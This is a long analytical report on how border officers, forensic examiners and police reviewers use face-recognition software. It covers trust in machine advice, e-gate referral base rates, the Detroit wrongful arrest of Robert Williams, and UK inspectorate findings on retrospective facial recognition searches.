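Averaging also takes time, because someone has to judge every pair. Knoche and Rigoll's participants took nearly 11 seconds per pair on their first set, which would remove much of the benefit of an automated gate. Consulting people only on uncertain cases saves time but leaves errors the machine makes with high confidence unchecked.

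Phillips and colleagues argue that fusion has the social benefit of keeping a person involved, but a person whose rating is half of an average has less control than a reviewer who can accept or reject a decision. If an officer rates two faces as different but the traveller gets through because the average indicates a match, the officer can reasonably say that they would have stopped the traveller. An agency that used averaging would need to decide in advance who is responsible for that outcome and whether the officer may stop the traveller anyway.

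## Applying the results to trained staff and identity checks

Most people in the advice experiments were students or paid volunteers, not staff who check identities for a living. Researchers have good evidence on how well such staff match faces unaided, but very little on how they use a machine's advice. The job also differs from the experimental task, because an officer deals with a live traveller, a queue and a different mix of cases.

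### Passport officers

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office on normal working days. The officers averaged more than eight years in the job, and all but three had taken a short course in comparing faces. The researchers gave three tests, and most officers took only some of them.

| Test | Officers | Comparison group | Result |
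|---|---|---|---|
| Live person against a photograph on a laptop | 30 | None | Officers rejected 6% of valid photographs and accepted 14% of fraudulent ones |
| New photograph against a two-year-old one or official photo-ID | 27 | 38 students | No significant difference overall; the two groups together got 70.9% of match pairs and 89.4% of mismatch pairs right |
| Short Glasgow test | 30 | 194 volunteers from 2010 | Officers 79.2%, volunteers 81.3% |

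The small sample could hide a real difference between the officers and the volunteers, but not a large one. Based on the published averages and spreads on the Glasgow test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the officers scoring about six points worse than the volunteers to about two points better. The officers saw each pair for only six seconds, on one large screen shared by the whole group, which may have lowered their scores slightly.

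The officers did have an advantage on one part of the second test. Students were much worse at matching a new photograph to official ID than to a two-year-old photograph of the same person, while officers did about equally well with both. Officers handle official ID every day, so their advantage could be a real professional skill. They also took much longer to answer than the students, so the advantage could equally come from effort.

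Length of service did not predict accuracy on any of the tests. White and colleagues point out that officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, which makes it hard to improve with practice. Officers who use face search every day were no better than students either, according to *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*.

Individual scores vary very widely around the averages. Some participants got everything right, while a significant proportion scored below 70% on tasks where guessing gives 50%. In research that Carragher and Hancock cite, passport officers' scores ranged from 57% to 95%. An agency could therefore gain more by choosing people who are good at the task, as White and colleagues recommend, than by giving everyone the usual training. *Two Out of Three Ain’t Bad* (2026) puts the benefit of courses lasting hours or days at around 6%, or nothing.

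### Forensic examiners

Forensic examiners are better than untrained people at matching faces. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that they scored 90% on a difficult test of face pairs, against 82% for students. In an earlier study, which Papesh describes in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* (2018), their lead over novices was larger when people had longer to look. The researchers who ran that earlier study thought this might be because examiners work feature by feature.

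That method can't be the whole explanation, because the Sydney officers' course also taught them to break the face into parts and compare each one. Examiners may do better because they have more training, more time or more natural ability, and motivation probably plays a part. Bobak, Dowsett and Bate (2016), in *Solving the Border Control Problem*, note that examiners in one study beat students on all three tests, but on two of them did not beat colleagues from the same organisation whose jobs involved no face matching. Students working for course credits may have tried less hard.

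Papesh notes that examiners also work under little time pressure. A border officer with a queue works in conditions much closer to the passport officers', so volunteers' unaided accuracy is a reasonable first guess for border staff but a poor one for examiners.

The gain from advice will differ for the same reason. Suppose people adopt the machine's answer in 37% of disagreements, the rate that fitted one of Carragher and Hancock's good systems, and the machine is 97.6% accurate. Someone who gets 75% of pairs right alone would gain about eight percentage points from the advice, and someone who gets 90% right would gain about three. Tests of unaided accuracy cannot show whether staff adopt the machine's answer as often as volunteers do. Carragher and colleagues call for experiments with professionals who already use these systems.

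### Trust in the system

Trust is one reason staff might respond to advice differently from volunteers. In Carragher and colleagues' experiment with a 95% accurate system, advice raised average accuracy from 82.2% to 91.3%. The 160 participants rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 10 before the half of the experiment with advice, so a good experience of using it can't have influenced the ratings. The researchers subtracted each person's confidence from their trust and compared the result with how much of their possible improvement they achieved. The correlation was 0.32, so people with more relative trust tended to gain more, though most of the variation had other causes.

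The researchers also asked directly whether participants trusted the system to help them.

| | Trusted the system (130 people) | Did not trust it (30 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median gain in accuracy with advice | 10 points | 6.25 points |
| Right on the system's error pairs, without advice | 78% | 79% |
| Right on the system's error pairs, with its wrong advice | 53% | 67% |

People who trusted the system more gave up more of their own wrong answers when it was right, but also more of their own right answers when it was wrong. They were more accurate overall because the system was right 19 times out of 20.

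A rough calculation shows where that advantage would end. With wrong advice, accuracy fell by about 12.5 points more among the trusting group than among the others. Let *g* be the trusting group's extra gain on pairs with right advice. Treating the medians as averages, the trusting group gained 3.75 points more overall, so

0.95·*g* − 0.05 × 12.5 = 3.75,

which gives a *g* of about 4.6 points. If the system were right on a share *a* of pairs, trust would stop paying when *a* × 4.6 = (1 − *a*) × 12.5, or at an accuracy of about 73%. With only 30 people in one group and four error pairs in the whole test, the true figure could be well away from 73%. But there must be a break-even point somewhere if trust helps with right advice and hurts with wrong advice.

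No agency would buy a system that was 73% accurate. But what matters to an officer is how often the advice is right on the cases they review, which can be very different from the system's overall accuracy.

Staff may also trust the system more than volunteers do because they use it more. Average trust rose from 7.46 to 7.78 over one short session, and 14 of the 30 people who had not trusted the system said afterwards that it had helped them. Participants got no feedback on their answers, so the increase had little to do with evidence that the system was right. However, most participants did not expect to use the advice well. They knew the system was 95% accurate, but on average they predicted they would score 81.5% with its help, and only 12 of the 160 expected to score higher than the system.

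To find people who work well with a system, an agency would do better to test their face matching than to ask how good they are. Participants who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7% without it, compared with 79.2% for the rest, while confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy in this experiment. Selecting people for high trust in the system is riskier, because those people accepted more of the errors that an officer is there to catch.

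### How a checkpoint differs from the laboratory

Staff also make mistakes when they compare a photograph with a live person. In the classic field test, in 1997, Richard Kemp, later one of the passport-office team, and two colleagues had supermarket cashiers check shoppers against the photographs on their credit cards. When a card showed someone else who resembled the shopper, the cashiers accepted it more than half the time.

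The Sydney officers accepted far fewer fraudulent photographs (14%), but their test was easier. The experimenters chose each false photograph from only 17 students of the applicant's sex, and the genuine photographs were a few days old. People who borrow a passport can look for a closer likeness, and a genuine passport photograph can be several years old. Officers would therefore probably accept determined impostors more than 14% of the time.

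Results from photograph tests are still somewhat informative about live checks. Among 28 officers who took both, those with higher Glasgow scores also tended to catch more of the live impostors, with a correlation of 0.43. Glasgow scores showed no such link with accuracy on genuine applicants, probably because nearly all the officers accepted nearly all of them. Neither the cashiers nor the officers had a machine's advice, so these studies can't show whether seeing a live face makes people more or less willing to overrule a machine.

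Volunteers lose nothing when they make a mistake, but an officer who admits an impostor may put others in danger, and one who stops a genuine traveller faces an angry person and a growing queue. These higher stakes could make officers compare faces more carefully, as the Sydney officers' slower answers suggest. They could also make officers defer to the machine, since a decision that matches its result is easier to defend afterwards. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

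Most advice experiments give participants no feedback, which is fairly realistic because officers get little, mostly about travellers they wrongly stopped.

The trust experiment took 16 minutes on average and the time-pressure experiment by Hua and colleagues took 22, much less than an officer's shift. Participants in *Face matching in a long task* became less accurate over time despite breaks. If officers do the same over a shift, good advice could correct more errors, but tired officers might also accept bad advice more readily.

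Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds for each passenger at passport control. In that time the officer also has to handle the document and deal with the traveller, so the time spent on the face may be much the same as the five or six seconds that volunteers usually take over a pair. Less time generally means lower unaided accuracy, and there is no reason to think that officers are an exception.

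Faces are harder to match when they appear on a realistic identity document, according to research that Fysh and Bindemann cite. But an officer can also ask the traveller questions or look for another document, and someone who has borrowed a passport may give a poor answer. How often this corrects a mistaken judgement of the face is unknown. A calm traveller with good answers could also persuade the officer to ignore a face that doesn't match.

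### Which travellers the gate refers

E-gate software determines which travellers an officer has to deal with. Frontex's 2015 *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* set limits of 0.1% for false matches and 5% for false non-matches.

Suppose 10,000 travellers use a gate that only just meets these limits, and 100 of them are impostors. The gate refers 5% of the 9,900 genuine travellers, or 495, and 99.9% of the impostors, or nearly all 100. The officer sees about 595 people, of whom 17% are impostors. If there is only one impostor among the 10,000, the gate refers about 500 genuine travellers and, almost certainly, the impostor, so only 0.2% of the people the officer sees are impostors.

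The Entry/Exit System, the European Union's register of short-stay visitors from outside the Union, has newer and stricter limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) requires a false non-match rate below 1% at a false match rate of 0.05%. These limits apply only to checks against that register, but they show how better software changes the officer's caseload.

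| Limits | Impostors among 10,000 | Genuine travellers referred | Impostors referred | Impostors as a share of referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontex, 2015 | 100 | 495 | 99.9 | 17% |
| Frontex, 2015 | 1 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Entry/Exit System, 2019 | 100 | 99 | 99.95 | 50% |
| Entry/Exit System, 2019 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 1% |

Real gates also refer people whose faces the camera fails to capture in time, so the number of genuine travellers referred could be higher. A system that does better than its limits would refer fewer. The number of impostors is much harder to establish. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes genuine passports in the wrong hands as a key enabler of organised crime at the UK border, but says the true scale of the problem is unknown.

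The software gives the same advice, "no match", for every traveller in the referral queue whom it managed to compare. Under the Frontex limits, that advice is right 17% of the time in the first example and 0.2% of the time in the second, although the same system is at least 95% accurate over all 10,000 travellers. Trusting the software therefore lowers accuracy at this desk, contrary to the experimental finding, because an officer who trusted it as much as the volunteers trusted theirs would stop hundreds of innocent people.

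The officer's own errors also matter more when impostors are rare. If officers judged the referred travellers as accurately as the Sydney officers judged live applicants, they would reject 6% of genuine people and accept 14% of impostors. With 100 impostors in the crowd, they would reject 86 of them and 30 genuine travellers, so about three in four rejections would be right. With one impostor, they would still reject 30 genuine travellers, and fewer than 3% of their rejections would be right. An officer in the second situation would soon learn to expect innocent explanations, much as volunteers lean towards "same" when they know or can learn that mismatches are rare.

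Even these figures are probably optimistic. The gate rejects genuine travellers partly because they look unlike their photographs, and people tend to find the same faces hard to match.

The calculation also assumes that impostors are no more likely to pass than random strangers. Frontex recommends measuring false matches by comparing each traveller's live image with the passport photographs of the last ten travellers, over at least 30,000 comparisons. Like NIST's tests, this leaves out impostors who choose a lookalike's passport. Suppose that 5% of such impostors pass. Five of the 100 would then get through the gate, and the officer would see the other 95, who would make up 16% of referrals instead of 17%. That change is too small to detect from the referral figures, so an agency could have a serious problem with lookalikes without noticing it.

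Only the officer who monitors the gates could catch those five. Frontex requires the monitoring screen to show at least the overall result and recommends showing both face images with it. This setup looks much like a laboratory trial with the label "same", except that the officer does not have to answer and nearly every label is right.

How hard false matches are to spot depends on the software. Edakoth and colleagues found that the rate at which reviewers accepted false matches varied nearly twofold across four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. Two gates that meet the same limits can therefore leave their officers with errors that are not equally hard to catch. The threshold also matters. If it is set to allow one false match in 1,000 comparisons between random strangers, about nine in ten of those false matches would fall in the study's most lenient band, where reviewers accepted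 8.5%. Lookalikes would put more of the errors in the harder bands. The reviewers also saw no "match" label that might have swayed them.

Kokje and colleagues suggest sending people only the cases the system is uncertain about. A gate could do this by referring weak matches as well as failed ones. Some lookalikes would then reach an officer, along with more genuine travellers, and the agency would have to decide how many extra referrals to accept for each impostor sent to an officer.

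### What carries over to the checkpoint

The experiments are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size.

| Feature of the job | What carries over | Field measurement that would settle the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Passport staff instead of volunteers | Size of unaided accuracy, roughly; direction of the pull of advice, probably | The same advice experiment with officers and volunteers |
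| Forensic examiners instead of volunteers | Direction at most | The same experiment with examiners |
| Live person | Direction: people still accept lookalikes | Test travellers with borrowed documents |
| Stakes | Neither | Unannounced test travellers, compared with the same officers' scores in an announced test |
| Feedback | Direction, since both settings give little | Test travellers before and after officers start to receive results |
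| Fatigue | Direction of the loss in unaided accuracy | Test travellers early and late in a shift |
| Time per traveller | Direction of the loss in unaided accuracy | Test travellers in quiet and busy periods |
| Documents and questioning | Neither | Officers' decisions before and after they question a test traveller |
| Referred cases | Direction of the leaning towards "same"; not the benefit of trust | Test travellers among the people the gate refers |

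Ordinary records can't replace the test travellers because they don't count the impostors who got through. They can show how often officers stop genuine people, because those people eventually prove who they are. The European Commission recognises a similar problem in its rules for monitoring accuracy, where it calls comparisons between a traveller and their own record only "assumed" to be genuine because some of the travellers may be impostors.

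The most useful measurement would come from a randomised test at staffed desks. Volunteers would present passports belonging to people who resemble them, and a second officer would wait behind the desk to stop anyone who got through. The screen would wrongly show "match" for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers and "offline" for the rest. The difference in officers' acceptance rates between the two groups would measure the over-reliance that the laboratory experiments try to estimate, but in real staff who face queues and can ask questions.

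If officers accept 14% of impostors without advice, about 240 test travellers in each group would be enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 24%. In practice, an agency would need more travellers and should use many different pairs of faces, because officers differ in ability and some lookalikes are much better than others. Genuine travellers would also have to pass through the same desks, with the screen sometimes showing "match" and sometimes "offline", so that the agency could see whether the advice prevents any wrongful stops.

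## Applying the results to police searches

Unlike a border officer, a detective who runs a face search on a still from a shop camera has no claimed identity to check, so the software has to suggest who the person might be. In Britain, the software searches a database of photographs taken on arrest, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any match to an investigating officer.

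### Why the wrong candidate looks right

A large database contains strangers who look very much like the suspect, and the software is built to find them. If strangers' similarity scores followed a bell curve, the eighth-best candidate would score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average in a database of 10,000 strangers, and about 4.8 above it in a database of 10 million. Real scores don't follow the curve exactly, but the top-scoring strangers do resemble the suspect more closely as the database grows.

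How strongly a resemblance counts against a man depends on how police found him. If they already suspected him for some other reason and he looks like the person in the still, that is evidence against him, because few people look so alike. If software picked him out of 10 million people for his likeness, the resemblance is much weaker evidence, because someone in the database would have looked that similar even if the culprit was not in it.

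The culprit may well be missing from a collection of arrest photographs, since it can't include someone the police have never arrested. The still is also likely to be worse than any image a border officer works with, because shop cameras film from above and people move. A poor image hides the small differences that would rule out a lookalike.

### Reviewing a list of eight

The closest experiment to this job used passport photographs. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and three colleagues had commercial software search more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with an earlier photograph of the applicant, which for adults was nearly ten years old on average. They shuffled the eight faces to hide the software's ranking. Participants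 had to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. This is far better than the 11% expected from choosing at random among nine possible answers. But someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50% and never picked out an innocent person.

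Students made errors at similar rates whether or not the applicant was on the list, so when the applicant was absent, they chose an innocent person roughly half the time. The researchers attribute these mistakes to the size of the database. Ageing can make the right person harder to recognise, but it can't explain errors on lists that don't include that person. In an earlier study with ten-face lists, people had chosen the wrong faces from a much smaller collection, and the overall error rate was only 30%.

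An unplanned comparison in the second experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. People did slightly worse when the applicant was Caucasian (48.1% correct) than when the applicant was not (52.3%). About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software may have had more close lookalikes to choose from for them. If that is the reason, people from the group with the most photographs in the custody database are most at risk in a police search.

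The second experiment tested passport staff, who were checking about 60 such lists a day in their jobs. Everyone had 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Daily practice apparently did not make the review staff more accurate, as in other tests of passport officers. The examiners missed the applicant as often as everyone else but did better overall because they chose the wrong face less often. In a police search, fewer wrong choices would protect innocent people, although seven examiners are too few to show how large the advantage is. Individual staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct, so accuracy depends heavily on who reviews the list. *Selecting police super-recognisers* includes an eight-face list of this kind among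 its tests, and *Improving face identification with specialist teams* uses another to examine which passport staff should do the work.

### How often the right person is on the list

Half the lists in the passport experiments contained the applicant, but police searches succeed far less often. Scottish police ran 4,006 searches that produced 81 matches or leads, or 2.02%, according to a joint assurance review from the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. These figures combine searches of the Police National Database and a database of child abuse images, so the rate for ordinary crime could be somewhat different.

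Suppose the suspect is on 20 of 1,000 lists, and a reviewer errs as often as the students did, on about half of the lists that include the suspect and half of those that don't. The reviewer would find about ten suspects and pick an innocent person from about 490 of the 980 lists without a suspect.

If Scottish police had picked someone from half their lists, they would have recorded about 2,000 leads instead of 81, unless they discarded most of them before counting. Real operators are therefore probably much more willing than the students to answer "not there". This would fit the experiments on identity checks, where people who know that one answer is rare tend to give it less often. At a border, the rare answer is "different", so this tendency lets impostors through. In a police search, where the rare answer is "same", it makes operators less likely to pick an innocent person but more likely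 to miss a suspect.

The 2% figure doesn't measure how many of the 81 leads pointed to the right person. To find out, police would need to slip lists with a known answer into the daily work, as White and his colleagues suggest for passport offices. Some of those lists should contain no correct candidate, or the test would measure only missed suspects.

### How long the list should be

A longer list is more likely to include the right person, if that person is in the database, but it also includes more lookalikes. Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018), in *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, tested lists of different lengths on inexperienced and experienced reviewers. With lists of 100 faces, both groups found the right person less often, chose the wrong person more often, and were slower and less confident.

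Their analysis of response times suggests why. Accurate answers tended to come quickly. People who had searched without success seemed to start guessing, and a longer list gives them more faces to guess from. When an investigator keeps looking because the case is serious, the extra searching may therefore produce more errors than correct identifications.

There is less reason to use long candidate lists when the software ranks well, because the right person is usually near the top. In an official test that searched 1.6 million police photographs, the algorithm used in the passport experiments put the right person among the top eight about 90% of the time. A police force could check how many of its confirmed matches ranked below, for example, tenth place, and cut the list there if there were hardly any.

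Averaging a person's rating with the machine's helped in some tests with pairs of faces, but it is less promising for police searches. UNSW reports perfect accuracy from combining one examiner with the leading algorithm, and calls the result timely because Australian police were about to start searching large databases. That test also used pairs, however, whereas a police search produces a list of candidates who all have high scores. The score therefore adds little to help the reviewer tell a suspect from a lookalike.

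### Layout and percentages in the Italian police system

Italian police use a system called SARI, which searches more than 10 million images. It always returns 50 candidates, ranked by similarity, which is shown as a percentage. Operators can view the candidates four or eight at a time and click on any face to see it beside the suspect's. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) reproduced this procedure with 180 untrained people in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*. Each participant studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list of 50. They did this ten times, and the studied face was on five of the lists.

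The researchers split people into nine groups of 20, varying the layout of the faces and how percentages were used. Some groups saw a grid of faces, others saw four at a time in a column, and the rest saw one at a time. (The paper puts the number of faces in the grid at eight in one place and six in another.) Some groups saw no percentages, some saw them, and the rest saw them but were told to ignore them, as police officers sometimes are.

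People judged 67% of lists correctly with the grid, compared with 57% when they saw one face at a time and 56% when they saw four. When the right person was absent, they picked someone 28% of the time with the grid and about 40% of the time with the other layouts. The percentages people were shown had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but the averages for the nine groups complicate both results.

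| Layout | No percentages | Percentages | Percentages, told to ignore them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 65% | 65% | 73% |
| Four at a time | 63% | 51% | 55% |
| One at a time | 65% | 58% | 48% |

The grid had an advantage only in the groups that saw percentages; otherwise, layout made practically no difference. This pattern could be chance, since each figure is based on 20 people and is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the statistical test for it was not significant (*p* = 0.15). If the pattern is real, the percentages do harm when people see only a few candidates at once, perhaps because "82%" is more persuasive alone than beside seven similar numbers.

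Telling people to ignore the percentages is not a promising remedy. Among people who saw one face at a time, those told to ignore the percentages chose an innocent person from 52% of the lists that didn't include the right person, compared with 24% for those who saw no percentages. They also made more side-by-side comparisons, about 47 over the ten lists against 27. These groups are small too, but the students whom Fysh and Bindemann told to ignore labels were also influenced by them. A police force that doesn't want its operators to use the percentages can leave them off the screen.

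People who made more side-by-side comparisons gave slightly fewer correct answers (a correlation of −0.18), but this is not a reason to make fewer comparisons.

People probably click more often on a face they are unsure of, so the difficulty may cause the extra comparisons rather than result from them.

Another important difference from police searches is that participants had to memorise the face first, whereas a SARI operator can see the suspect's image throughout. The experiment therefore tested memory as well as matching. Naser and colleagues recommend the grid as the standard layout. Repeating the experiment with the image always on the screen, real operators and more than 20 people in each group would show whether it should be.

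### A wrongful arrest, step by step

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched for his face using a still from the security video, and an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams came up among the candidates. The report sent to Detroit police warned that it was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest.

A detective showed a line-up of six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. Williams later worked out that he had been driving home from work at about the time of the theft, and had posted a video from the car. Prosecutors dropped the case.

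| Step | What went wrong | Could a face-matching experiment reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Search and review | The reviewer accepted a lookalike from a poor still | Yes, with poor images and lists that lack the right person |
| Report to the detective | The detective treated a lead as close to an identification | Partly: it could test whether the wording changes how people judge the faces |
| Line-up | The "witness" knew the thief only from the same video | Yes, by measuring how often people pick the software's candidate over the other faces |
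| Decision to arrest | Police did not establish where Williams had been | No |
| Detention | Police kept holding him after seeing him in person | Partly: it could test the comparison of faces, but not the reluctance to release a suspect |

Better face matching at the first step would have prevented everything that followed. But some lookalikes will fool any reviewer, and a wrongly matched suspect then depends on checks that don't involve faces. Only a case-file experiment could test those checks.

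### What a photo line-up adds

A line-up seems to offer a second opinion from someone who has never seen the software's result. Its value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the witness chooses the suspect if he is guilty divided by the probability that the witness chooses him if he is innocent. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the line-up by this ratio gives the odds after the witness chooses him.

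In a good line-up, an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do. If witnesses choose somebody from 60% of line-ups without the culprit, they choose each of the six people in about 10% of those line-ups. If they also choose a guilty suspect 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6.

A face search undermines this arrangement because the software picked the suspect from perhaps millions of people for his resemblance to the culprit, while a detective picked the other five from whatever photographs were convenient. Naser and colleagues describe research on eyewitnesses suggesting that people tend to choose the face closest to their memory, and the next closest if the culprit is missing. An innocent lookalike could therefore attract most of the choices. If he gets 45%, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.3.

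The next table starts from a 10% chance that the software's candidate is the culprit. All the figures are invented.

| Further evidence | Chance of it if he is guilty | Chance of it if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from a line-up of equally close lookalikes | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Chosen from a line-up where he is clearly the closest | 60% | 45% | 13% |
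| Phone records place him near the shop at the time | 80% | 2% | 82% |

The phone record is much stronger evidence because an innocent man's face has no influence on where his phone was. It would be much weaker evidence if he worked next door to the shop.

Choosing the other five faces from the same search would make the line-up fairer, since all six would then be lookalikes. It would also make the witness's task much harder, as the passport experiments show. But it wouldn't fix a line-up like the one in Detroit, where the witness had seen only the video. She was comparing the man in the video with the same photograph the software had wrongly matched to him, so her choice was just another face-matching judgment.

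Williams sued, and Detroit settled in 2024 on terms that address this problem. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a line-up that directly follows one. After a face search, they must have independent evidence against the suspect before holding a line-up.

### What the inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2026, HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, published *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, its report on face searches, which British police call retrospective facial recognition. The report describes the searches as a valuable tool when police use them appropriately. But the inspectors found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match through further enquiries.

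Inspectors found that officers had relied too heavily on a facial recognition result and taken inappropriate action in a small number of cases, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found police had searched with blurred images and images containing several faces.

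The misunderstanding is worrying because less experienced investigators, who are more likely to have it, are also more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. The article describes a Home Office survey of 779 users of the Police National Database, in which roughly a third did not know that a match falls short of the legal standard for evidence of identification. Only 13% of eligible users took part, and they may well have been more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the true share could be higher.

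Police in the UK request more than 300,000 of these searches a year, but forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance. The inspectors also could not establish whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch points to two earlier British cases: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden who ended up in court. Two known cases are too few to estimate a rate, particularly when forces keep poor records of how they use the results.

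Audits might fill some of the gap, but National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC suggest that most forces don't do them properly. Forces must audit 1% of their search records, and 12 of 43 were known to have done so. Two of those had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Of the rest, seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent incomplete information or none.

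Biometric Update also describes a dispute over the threshold. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm returned more false positives for some demographic groups at the setting then in use. Police raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The chiefs' council told chief constables about the change in November 2024, but lowered the threshold later that month after police who used the algorithm complained.

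The lower threshold could be defensible if reviewers reliably removed the extra wrong candidates, but the experiments give little reason to assume they do. A force also can't tell from its number of successful matches how many innocent people it has investigated. Before choosing a threshold, police could run the same test images at each one and count the wrong candidates that reviewers fail to reject in each demographic group.

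Searching more than one database raises a similar problem. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that Metropolitan Police staff told auditors they search the national database only when the force's own system finds no match. This avoids unnecessary searches, but when the suspect is in neither database, the second search presents a new set of lookalikes to someone who has already reviewed one set and found no match.

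### Corroboration and a second reviewer

Corroboration is the better supported of the two main safeguards, although that support comes more from reasoning about evidence than from experiments. It works when the new evidence could not be wrong for the same reasons as the face match. Phone records, fingerprints, stolen goods and a checked alibi all qualify. Another officer's opinion of the photographs does not, nor does a description that fits the suspect only because it was taken from the still image.

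The rule is only useful if investigators know it and have time to follow it. The inspectorate made 16 recommendations, including better guidance and training for investigators. A force could check whether they work by taking a random sample of cases and recording what independent evidence the police had before each arrest that followed a search. This would measure what investigators do, which training records and exam scores do not.

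The other safeguard is to have a second person check the match. Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification by a remote biometric system before anyone acts on it. But the article also lets the EU or a member state waive this requirement by law for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The check may therefore be missing from police searches that lead to an arrest.

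A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each accepts a wrong candidate 20% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only 4% of wrong candidates. But suppose one wrong candidate in five is a close lookalike whom each reviewer accepts 80% of the time, and each accepts the others 5% of the time. Each reviewer still accepts 20% on average, but both will accept about 13%. Face searches produce close lookalikes, so 13% is probably closer to the truth than 4%.

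Requiring two people to agree also loses true matches. The reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment recognised only about two-thirds of match pairs. If two such reviewers missed pairs independently, both would recognise only about 44%. Police should know about this loss, though they might accept it in return for fewer wrongful arrests.

British procedure already involves two people, since the operator passes a confirmed match to the investigating officer for review. The officer knows that the software matched the faces and that a trained colleague agreed. Howard and colleagues found that a label influenced people about equally whether they believed it came from a computer or a person, so the officer may be agreeing with the earlier decisions more than making a fresh judgement. This is why it matters that the European rule requires two people to check a match separately.

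The advice experiments by Carragher and Hancock, Fysh and Bindemann, Howard, Mueller and Kokje all tested people one at a time, so they can't show how well two reviewers do when both see the machine's result. Phillips and colleagues averaged the ratings of two people, but neither had seen the machine's result. Jain and colleagues combined the votes of people who had seen an AI system's evidence, but those people were judging written claims, not faces.

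A direct test would give the same candidate lists, showing the software's ranking, to single reviewers, to pairs who answer separately, and to pairs in which the second reviewer sees the first one's choice. Most lists should lack the right person, as in real searches. The researcher would count how often reviewers in each arrangement pick an innocent person and how often they miss the suspect. The test should use many different faces, because two reviewers who both reject an easy lookalike might not reject a hard one.
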